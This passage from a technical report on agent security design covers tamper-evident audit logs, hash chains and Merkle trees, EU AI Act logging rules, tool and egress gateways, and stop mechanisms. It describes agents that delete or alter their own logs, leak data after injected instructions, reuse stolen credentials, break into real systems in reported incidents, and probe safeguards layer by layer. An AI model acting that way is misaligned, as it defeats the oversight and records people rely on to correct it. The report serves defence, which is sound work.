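The shop can test its log by comparing it each night with the payment service's own list of refunds. A refund that appears only on the payment service's list means somebody found a route around the harness. OpenAI benefited from a similar comparison in July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and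 the same outside account during its investigation. The two companies' records were independent, so the match was strong evidence that both were investigating the same intrusion.

Attribution is harder when agents share credentials, as many of OpenAI's did for the package service. A log that identified users only by that credential couldn't show which agent had acted. A signature shows which key signed an entry, but someone other than the key's owner may have used it. The shop should give each agent its own identity, have the harness attach that identity to the entry, and store the signing key where no agent can read it.

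An entry must also distinguish the agent's actions from those of the person it works for. When Copilot's log worked properly, it recorded a file access as a Copilot interaction on the user's behalf, rather than as the user opening the file directly. Pistachio considers this the right behaviour. An investigator can then tell an employee who copied a hundred files from one whose assistant searched through them.

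### Storage that the agent can't write to

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and text injected into the feedback makes the agent request a database command that also deletes the audit log. If the log is in the same database and the agent's tool has permission to delete tables, one call destroys the evidence along with everything else. PocketOS lost its volume's backups in much the same way.

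The log should be in a separate account where the harness can add entries but can't edit or delete existing ones. A record that the agent can't alter is tamper-resistant. A tamper-evident record gives weaker protection, because someone may still be able to change it, although others can detect the change. Detecting that entries were deleted doesn't restore them.

Tamper evidence is still worth having in a tamper-resistant store, because the store's administrators may make mistakes or have their credentials stolen. It also lets an outside auditor check the log without trusting the company that keeps it.

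### A chain of five refunds

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. A hash chain combines each entry with the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

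A toy hash function that starts at zero shows the effect. For each refund, it multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the amount in euros and keeps the last three digits. In the table, someone has changed the third refund from 90 euros to 9.

| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Altered refund | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 020 | 20 | 020 |
| 2 | 35 | 775 | 35 | 775 |
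| 3 | 90 | 765 | 9 | 684 |
| 4 | 15 | 320 | 15 | 323 |
| 5 | 40 | 880 | 40 | 991 |

If the intruder changes only the amount, the third stored hash is still 765. Anyone who recomputes it gets 684 and knows that something is wrong. (This toy function would be useless in practice. A refund of 1,090 euros gives the same hash as one of 90.)

A more careful intruder also replaces the last three hashes with 684, 323 and 991. The altered log is then consistent, so nobody can detect the change from the log alone. An auditor who had noted 880 as the fifth hash would see that it had changed. The latest hash must therefore be stored somewhere the intruder can't write, such as an auditor's server or an account with a different company.

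Detecting deletions from the end of the log requires a separate check. If the intruder removes entries 4 and 5, the remaining three form a valid chain that ends in 765. An auditor who has the number of entries as well as the latest hash can see that two are missing. But if the auditor's last note was "three entries, 765", the auditor cannot tell that entries 4 and 5 ever existed.

The harness should therefore send the auditor the count and the latest hash at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. The auditor should treat a missing message as an alarm. With one message a minute, an intruder who takes over the log can remove about a minute of past entries undetected.

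An intruder who takes over the harness can also write false entries from then on. Schneier and Kelsey considered this problem in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They wanted to protect the entries that a machine wrote before an attacker captured it. In their design, the machine first shares a secret key with a trusted computer. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for an entry, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one:

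*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ)

If an agent gains control of the harness just before the fourth entry, it finds *k*₄ but can't work backwards to *k*₃, so it can't forge a new code for the 90-euro refund. The trusted computer still has the original secret, so it can recompute every key and detect changes to the first three entries. It can't prevent the harness from writing a false fourth entry.

### Merkle trees

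Checking one entry in a hash chain is slow. To confirm that the first refund belongs to a chain of a million entries, an auditor has to recompute every later hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach used a tree of hashes instead. They estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event belonged to a log of 80 million events, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

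Trees of this kind are called Merkle trees. With four entries, the log first hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally combines the two pairs:

*a* = *H*(*e*₁), *b* = *H*(*e*₂), *c* = *H*(*e*₃), *d* = *H*(*e*₄)

*p* = *H*(*a*, *b*), *q* = *H*(*c*, *d*)

root = *H*(*p*, *q*)

To check the third entry, an auditor who has the root needs only *d* and *p*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *q*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ entries (about a million), the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

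Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in this way. Its logs can also prove that a newer tree only adds entries to an older one, so auditors can detect altered or deleted entries. As with the chain, someone outside must have kept the older root. Auditors should also compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest log operator could show each of them a different tree.

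The shop handles perhaps a few hundred refunds a day, so a chain is enough. A tree becomes useful if a bank or a customer disputes a refund, because the shop can prove that the entry was in the log without handing over other customers' entries.

### What AARM and AEGIS record

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes an open specification, published in February, for systems that check an agent's actions before they run. Such a system must produce a signed receipt for every action, including those it refuses or postpones. The receipt has to contain:

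- the tool, the operation, its parameters and the time
- the session, with what the agent had done and read so far
- the person the agent works for, the service account, the particular agent and their permissions
- the decision, the rule that applied and the reason
- any approval or postponement, with who decided and when
- the result, with details of any error

With these records, an investigator looking into the 40,000 deleted orders could compare the time and content of the approval with what the command did. Refused actions are worth recording too, because a series of them may be the earliest sign that an agent is looking for a way around its limits.

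The protection against alteration is weaker than the list suggests. A signature shows that nobody has changed a receipt, but each receipt is signed separately, so if someone deletes one, the signatures on the others remain valid. Errico recommends a hash chain for the log of session context but doesn't require it, and leaves chained storage of the receipts to future work. A system can therefore conform to the specification and still lose a receipt without anyone noticing.

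Errico also suggests that busy systems may need to generate receipts asynchronously, while still deciding on each action before it runs. An action could then take effect before its receipt exists, so such a system should at least save a short entry first and add the signature and details later.

How complete the receipts are depends on where the checks take place. Errico compares four places.

| Where the system checks actions | What it can record | What it may miss |
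|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Tool calls with their arguments | Shell commands and direct connections |
| A library inside the agent's program | Tool calls, the user's request and often the agent's reasoning | Calls from code that doesn't use the library |
| The operating system's kernel | Files opened, connections made and programs started | What an action means, such as which customer an email concerned |
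| A vendor's hosted service | Whatever the vendor makes available | Whatever the vendor leaves out |

Copilot's customers were in the last row. They controlled neither the network nor the program, so they had no independent way to record what Copilot did inside Microsoft's service. Errico wants vendors to let a customer's own policy service check each action before it runs, and to export receipts for the customer's records. That would help, but he acknowledges that the customer would still have to trust the vendor to send every action through the check.

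AEGIS, an existing program by Yuan and colleagues, combines a check on tool calls with an audit log. A library intercepts the model's tool calls and sends them to a gateway, which allows them, blocks them or holds them for human review. The log stores the decision and details of any review. For a blocked call, it also keeps the arguments and the assessed risk. AEGIS signs each record with a key specific to the agent and links the records in a SHA-256 chain. The chain can reveal a record missing from the middle, which AARM's required signatures can't do alone. To detect records missing from the end, someone would still have to keep the latest hash elsewhere.

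The whole check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call in a test of 1,000 calls, so delay is little reason to leave it out. The evaluation covers blocked attacks, delay and false alarms, but not attempts to alter the log. AEGIS also doesn't cover calls that bypass its library. An agent with a shell might make such calls, and they would be missing from the chain even if it passed every test.

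Yuan and colleagues contrast AEGIS with monitoring products such as Langfuse, Helicone and Arize, which record agents' activity but don't block it. Those products can help a company understand a failure. To be sure every action is recorded, the company needs to connect the audit log to the component that permits the action.

### Permanent logs and erasure

A complete record of the support agent's work contains customers' names, addresses and messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and it prohibits keeping such data longer than its purpose requires. But deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The GDPR has exceptions, such as for data a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so the shop needn't delete every refund record on request, but these exceptions don't justify keeping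 every email forever.

The simplest solution is to log less personal data. The entry for an email can contain the order number, the time, the decision and a hash of the text, while the text stays in the customer database. If the shop later deletes the text, the chain remains valid.

A plain hash may still give away short or predictable data. If the shop hashes a five-digit postcode, anyone can try all 100,000 possibilities and find the match. The shop can prevent this by hashing the data *d* together with a long random number *r*:

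*c* = *H*(*r*, *d*)

The log contains only *c*. The shop stores *r* with the data and deletes both together, after which guessing the postcode no longer helps.

When the log has to contain the text, the shop can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and calculate the hash chain from the encrypted version. To erase Anna's data, it destroys her key. The entries and their hashes stay in place, but nobody can read her messages. This works only if no copy of the key survives, including in backups, and the encryption remains secure for as long as the shop keeps the log.

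The shop can also start a new chain each month and delete old ones when their retention period ends. If it keeps the last hash of each deleted chain, the next month's chain still has a known starting point. Crosby and Wallach describe a method for deleting selected old events while proving that no others were deleted.

All these solutions create a legitimate way to destroy evidence, which a misbehaving agent could use. Customers may well send erasure requests to the support agent. If the agent could carry them out itself, it could destroy Anna's key to make its own dealings with her unreadable, or an attacker could ask it to do so after a theft. The agent should only pass such requests to a separate service, which should check who is asking and whether an investigation is under way, then record the date and scope of the erasure without repeating the erased data.

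### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after it goes on the market, and to monitor its operation in use. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets minimum log contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

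The appliedAI Institute notes that, for other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from poor human oversight, and these logs may show neither. For an approval, a fuller record would include what the approver saw as well as the final click.

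Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system, and also requires them to monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The control condition matters for hosted agents, because a deployer may have only the logs its vendor supplies.

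These duties start on the same dates as Article 14, in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, where all these articles appear.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require logs to be tamper-resistant or even tamper-evident. On their wording alone, a provider could keep the required logs in a file that its agent can change. Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It doesn't mention logs, and an agent that edits its own log isn't obviously a third party.

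Technical standards may fill some of this gap. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes two draft standards as of December 2025. The first, EN 18229-1, is meant to support compliance with the Act and refers to the second, ISO/IEC DIS 24970, for details of logging. The ISO draft calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs, and for secure backups of the logs that a company must keep for legal reasons. Under the draft, companies needn't keep other logs indefinitely. A provider following it would have to decide whether the agent's own account may write to or delete from the log.

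## How the cases fit into one architecture

Every safeguard relies on parts that must keep working whatever the agent does. The table applies the three questions to the main safeguards from the seven cases and names those parts.

| Safeguard | Can the agent keep it from running? | Can the agent alter it? | Can the agent mislead it? | Trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions: list in the prompt | Yes | No | Does not arise | The model |
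| Tool permissions: proxy that checks each call | No | No | No | Proxy, policy file, token issuer, tool registry |
| Credentials: freeze ordered in the conversation | Yes | No | Does not arise | The model |
| Credentials: narrow key behind a broker | No | No | No | Broker, its rules, the service that accepts the key |
| Personal data: classifier on outgoing email | No | No | Yes | Harness, classifier |
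| Personal data: readers rule | No | No | No, if the labels are right | Harness, labels, storage |
| Untrusted text: plan fixed before reading | No | No | About values, but not steps | Interpreter, tags on the data |
| Network egress: block at the boundary | No | No | No | Firewall, every service on the allowlist |
| Approvals: a person or a second model | No, if no broad rule skips it | No, if its settings are out of reach | Yes | Approval service, display, reviewer |
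| Audit records: entry taken from the assistant's answer | Yes, by its wording | No | Yes | The model |
| Audit records: entry from the enforcement point | No | No | No | Enforcement point, log store, its administrators |

The cases show that safeguards need to run in software outside the model so that an agent can neither skip nor alter them. The prompt, the freeze and Copilot's log entries all relied on the model, and each failed at least some of the time.

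A proxy stops a bad call before it takes effect, while a monitor or log reveals it afterwards. Finding it afterwards helps only if somebody can still stop the agent or repair the damage. OpenAI's monitoring was quick in September, but the model kept running for hours.

Some safeguards apply a fixed rule, and others rely on a reviewer's judgement. Judgement is needed for questions a fixed rule can't settle, such as whether a parcel was really damaged, but reviewers make mistakes, and an agent may learn to cause them.

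The shop should choose its safeguards by the kind of harm involved. It can absorb a wrong refund of 60 euros, so an employee's judgement and a nightly comparison of records are enough for refunds below the cap. But it can't recall a customer's record once it has been emailed to a stranger, so it needs a fixed rule that acts before the email leaves, with the classifier as a second check.

### Seven components for the shop

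Suppose the shop also lets its agent analyse orders by running code on a copy of the data without names, addresses or order numbers. The system then has seven components. The tool gateway now checks calls in place of the harness, so a flaw in the harness doesn't disable the checks.

| Component | Who may change its rules | What happens when it fails | What the agent can write to |
|---|---|---|---|
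| Model and harness | Developers, through a reviewed release | The session ends and an employee takes over | Replies, tool calls and a notes file |
| Execution sandbox | Infrastructure staff, by building a new sandbox | The agent works without code | Its working folder |
| Tool gateway | Two employees acting together | It refuses every call | The arguments of its calls |
| Credential broker | Account administrators | Requests get no key, so other services reject them | Nothing |
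| Egress gateway | Network administrators | It drops all traffic | The content of requests to permitted services |
| Approval service | Managers | Requests wait and then expire | Nothing, because the gateway files the requests |
| Log store | The administrator of a separate account | Refunds and emails stop | Nothing, because the gateway adds the entries |

These components fail closed, meaning they refuse an action when they can't check or record it. A timeout has to count as a refusal.

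Failing closed lets an attacker stop refunds by overloading the log store. The shop should therefore limit requests per session and let employees issue refunds from their own accounts. If employees can't do that, someone will probably switch the gateway off when the shop is busy.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a compromise used in the company's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes. If the enforcing component can't fetch new settings, it keeps using the last ones that worked. The agents can continue, but a permission the operator has just withdrawn may remain valid until the connection returns. The shop could let its gateway do the same for a few minutes, after which the old rules expire and the gateway refuses everything.

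### A refund and an attempted leak

Anna writes that her parcel arrived damaged, attaches a photo and asks for 60 euros back.

1. The harness opens a case and takes Anna's order and address from the shop's database. The model reads her message and requests the refund.
2. The tool gateway confirms that the order belongs to the case and that the amount is within the 100-euro limit. Because the amount is above 50 euros, the gateway holds the call and files a request with the approval service.
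3. An employee looks at the order, the photo and any earlier refunds, and approves. The approval service signs an approval for this order and amount that expires after ten minutes.
4. The gateway writes an "about to run" entry and waits for the log store to confirm it.
5. The credential broker adds the payment key, and the egress gateway lets the request through to the payment service.
6. The payment service checks the approval and its own total for the order, then pays.
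7. The gateway logs the payment service's answer and passes it to the harness. The model then writes to Anna.

If the model had requested 900 euros, the gateway would have rejected the call at step 2. If a bug had let the call through, the payment service would have rejected it at step 6.

Now suppose an attacker writes in Anna's name and hides an instruction in the message to send Ben's details and Anna's order history to an outside address. The agent obeys, but the gateway refuses to look up Ben's record because it doesn't belong to the case. The agent can read Anna's record, but the gateway won't email it to the new address. The agent then copies the order history into a program and tries to upload it from the sandbox, but the egress gateway drops the connection. The sandbox can contact only a package service that has no outside connection. Each refusal is logged, so the shop could end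 the session after the third.

The attacker has a better route if they can first change the address in Anna's customer account, because the shop's database then supplies the wrong address while every component works as designed. The shop must therefore trust the customer database and any process that changes addresses in it. After an address change, it could hold back emails containing personal data for a day and send a notice to the old address.

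### What must stay out of the agent's reach

If a coding agent's permission settings or hooks are in its working folder, the agent can edit them like any other file. Moving them elsewhere is necessary but may not be enough, because other files can change what the rules do. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* recommends keeping system folders read-only. An agent that could write to them might replace programs, change which certificates the machine trusts or redirect website names.

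OpenShell also records a fingerprint of each program allowed to use the network and refuses the program's connections if the fingerprint later changes. It takes the fingerprint when it first detects the program running, so it misses any earlier change.

An agent can also have delayed write access. Suppose it is allowed to propose changes to the shop's code, and a script accepts any proposal that passes the tests. If the gateway's rules are in the same repository, the agent can change them by proposing an edit that passes the tests.

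The rules don't need to be secret. Sistla and colleagues assume an attacker who knows Tether's entire policy but can't alter or bypass it.

Logs need the same separation. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, a data scientist suggests that either the agents or the platform that runs them write the agents' outputs to a plain-text file. That file is likely to survive a misbehaving agent only if the platform writes it and the agent can't write to it.

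A stop mechanism has to remove something the agent needs and can't replace. A message telling the agent to stop is an advisory check, and so is a stop file the agent can delete. Cutting off the model, as Control Room does, prevents new tool calls. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, so the shop's stop should also shut down the sandbox and make the broker withhold every key. The agent may request a stop, but only an employee should be able to lift one.

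### Designs from OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA

OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers building agents with its software, separates the harness from "compute", the sandbox where the agent runs commands and edits files. This lets developers keep approvals, audit logs and the information needed to resume a task in the harness, outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) gives security as one reason for the split, since developers should expect prompt injection and attempts to steal data. Shutting down a suspicious sandbox also loses less work, because the harness can continue from the last checkpoint in a new one.

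Developers can ignore the split and run the harness inside the sandbox. OpenAI notes that this is convenient for prototypes, but an agent that takes over the sandbox may then also get control of the approvals and logs. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, the agent's code can read one key even when outside credentials are kept behind a broker. OpenAI limits that key to connecting the sandbox to its service. Limiting what a key can do is sensible for any secret that has to stay within the agent's reach.

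Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is closest to the shop's tool gateway. Besides checking each call, it scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, inspects tool results before the agent reads them, keeps hash-chained logs and includes a kill switch. Microsoft says it fully covers seven of the ten risks on a published list for MCP. It only partly covers the other three, which include exposed tokens and unregistered tool servers, so a company would still want a broker and an egress gateway.

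The toolkit also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls after violations and can recover with good behaviour. A company should hesitate to base permissions on such a score, because an agent could follow the rules until it had permission to do something harmful.

NVIDIA's OpenShell combines a sandbox, a credential broker and an egress gateway. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes the current design, in which a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests and adds the real credentials. In the earlier design, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox.

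NVIDIA says OpenShell can run complete coding agents such as Claude Code. This puts the agent's harness inside the sandbox, whereas OpenAI recommends keeping it outside. Under NVIDIA's arrangement, an agent that takes over its sandbox may get past Claude Code's permission prompts, so the operator has to rely on the limits OpenShell sets around both the agent and its harness. Those limits apply to any harness, but the supervisor monitors network requests and may be unable to identify which customer or order a request concerns.

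OpenShell's defaults also need attention. It refuses connections to unlisted destinations, but its rules for individual requests start in a mode that logs violations and forwards them anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to test the rules, then switching to enforcement. If a company forgets to switch, OpenShell could log a prohibited deletion without blocking it. Approvals are also broad, because an operator's permission for a new destination lasts until somebody destroys the sandbox.

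Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce lets users approve such requests in Slack. This keeps the decision outside the sandbox, as long as the agent can't use Slack to approve its own requests.

In a post introducing OpenShell, NVIDIA claims that even a compromised agent can't leak credentials or private data. Its security guide contradicts this by calling every permitted destination a potential path for leaks. Sistla and colleagues add that OpenShell's allowlists keep no record of earlier actions, so they would allow the second upload in the Tether example.

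On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a hardware watchdog called Sentry. NVIDIA (2026) compares the approach to web browsers, which became safer by isolating each page instead of relying on web developers to behave well. Sentry runs on a separate processor, so an agent that took over its own machine should still be unable to switch Sentry off. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), that processor sits on the path between the agent and its model in one of NVIDIA's server designs. Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers, and HotHardware found few details behind the claim that it can contain an agent within milliseconds (*NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*).

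Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports the bolder claim that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which is possible but unproven. An allowlist that included OpenAI's package service would still have let the agents connect to it. Preventing the breach would have depended on strict rules for individual requests, or on Sentry recognising the misuse in time.

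### How much a second layer adds

Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 times:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both. If *p* is the failure rate of one layer and *b* is the share of failures with a common cause, then approximately

*P*(both fail) = *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081

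This is about 1 in 925, nearly eleven times the figure for independent layers. The table also shows the effect of a third layer that the same cause would disable.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two layers fail | All of three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,694 | 1 in 1,997 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

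If a tenth of failures are common to all layers, adding a third layer lowers the chance that every layer fails only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. Keeping two layers and halving the common share lowers it to 1 in 1,694. Before the shop buys another layer, it should check whether its existing ones share an administrator, a policy file, an operating system or a reviewing model.

Incidents at separate companies can also share a cause. SecurityWeek editor Kovacs reports that Anthropic and Meta had incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which models broke into real systems during tests connected with the same security firm, Irregular.

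These calculations treat failures as random, which is a better assumption for a worn-out disk than for an agent searching for a gap. Suppose each of two layers misses one in 100 variants of a request, and the agent can separately vary the part each layer checks. If it had to guess both parts at once, it would need about 10,000 attempts on average. If refusals show which layer blocked the request, it can work on one layer at a time and needs only about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in total.

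An agent that has found a gap can use it every time, so the failure rate for that request is 100% until somebody fixes the gap. The agent can also tell other agents about it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Refusals should therefore contain only what the agent needs to continue legitimate work, and repeated refusals should end the session long before the two-hundredth attempt.

### Testing the system without the model

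A control has to hold for every sequence of model outputs, so a test shouldn't depend on how well the current model behaves. The shop can set up a copy of the system with invented customers and replace the model with a program that issues arbitrary tool calls. The program should call tools that don't exist, request negative refunds, use other customers' orders, send enormous inputs, and repeat calls or make them in the wrong order. It should also run code in the sandbox that tries to connect to every kind of destination.

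The shop then looks for violations in the payment and mail services' own records, since a fault in the gateway could also affect the gateway's log. It should sometimes remove a rule to check that the test detects its absence.

Sistla and colleagues tested part of Tether in a similar way. Their program generated random chains of file operations for which it knew the correct decision. It carried out each operation using a randomly chosen method, such as an ordinary copy command or a transfer inside the operating system, and compared Tether's decision with the correct one.

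Next, the shop should disrupt each component by stopping it, slowing it down, filling its disk or giving it outdated settings, and check that the result matches the failure column of the design. It should test the stop mechanism the same way, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed in September.

Some failures produce no error message. For example, on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, OpenShell's outer network barrier works only if the operator has installed a networking component that enforces it. NVIDIA tells operators to verify this, and the most direct way is to attempt a forbidden connection.

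A proof about the rules can cover cases that a test would miss. OpenShell's policy prover checks whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's limits, and it can produce a concrete action that exceeds them. Tether can check a property such as "the agent never reads a secret file" for action sequences of any length. Both tools check a model of the system, so the shop still has to test the code that enforces the rules.

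Outside testers can find assumptions the builders share. OpenAI worked with CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, to look for security flaws in its agent products.

The shop should repeat all these tests after every change to a rule, tool, software package, network setting or credential. When the model changes, a proof about the gateway still holds, but the shop should repeat its tests of anything that relies on judgement, because the new model may find gaps that the old one missed.

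### Delay, refused work and upkeep

Automated checks add little delay. The median delays from FORGE, AEGIS and Shu's sealed approvals add up to about 30 milliseconds. The sum is rough because the figures come from different systems, but it is tiny compared with a model's response time. Human approval takes far longer, so the shop should reserve it for serious actions.

Refusing legitimate work can be a much bigger problem. In one AgentDojo test, for example, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with FIDES's rules as without them. The shop's narrow tools should prevent a drop that large. If its agent handles 300 requests a day and wrongly refuses 2% of them, employees get six extra cases, or half an hour of work at five minutes each. The shop should track these wrongful refusals, because staff who see too many will start asking for broader rules.

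The upkeep of safeguards varies with the agent's capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra compute for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development. OpenAI also kept a significant number of workloads paused in August until it could move them to environments that met its new security requirements. Such delays may cost a developer of frontier models more than the equipment.

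Companies can do much of this with ordinary tools. A Gartner analyst told IT Brew that they can build a sandbox from firewall rules and network segmentation, without a dedicated product. The chief AI officer of Avanade, a consultancy, won't let an agent go live until someone is assigned to respond when it breaks. That person also needs access to the mechanism that stops the agent.

The shop could also avoid running seven separate servers by putting the tool gateway, credential broker and egress gateway on one machine that the agent can't write to, and keeping the approval service and log store under separate accounts. Anyone who took over that machine would get past all three components at once. The payment service would still enforce its cap and its approvals, but nothing comparable would protect outgoing email. The next safeguard the shop pays for should therefore be a recipient check in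 the mail server itself.
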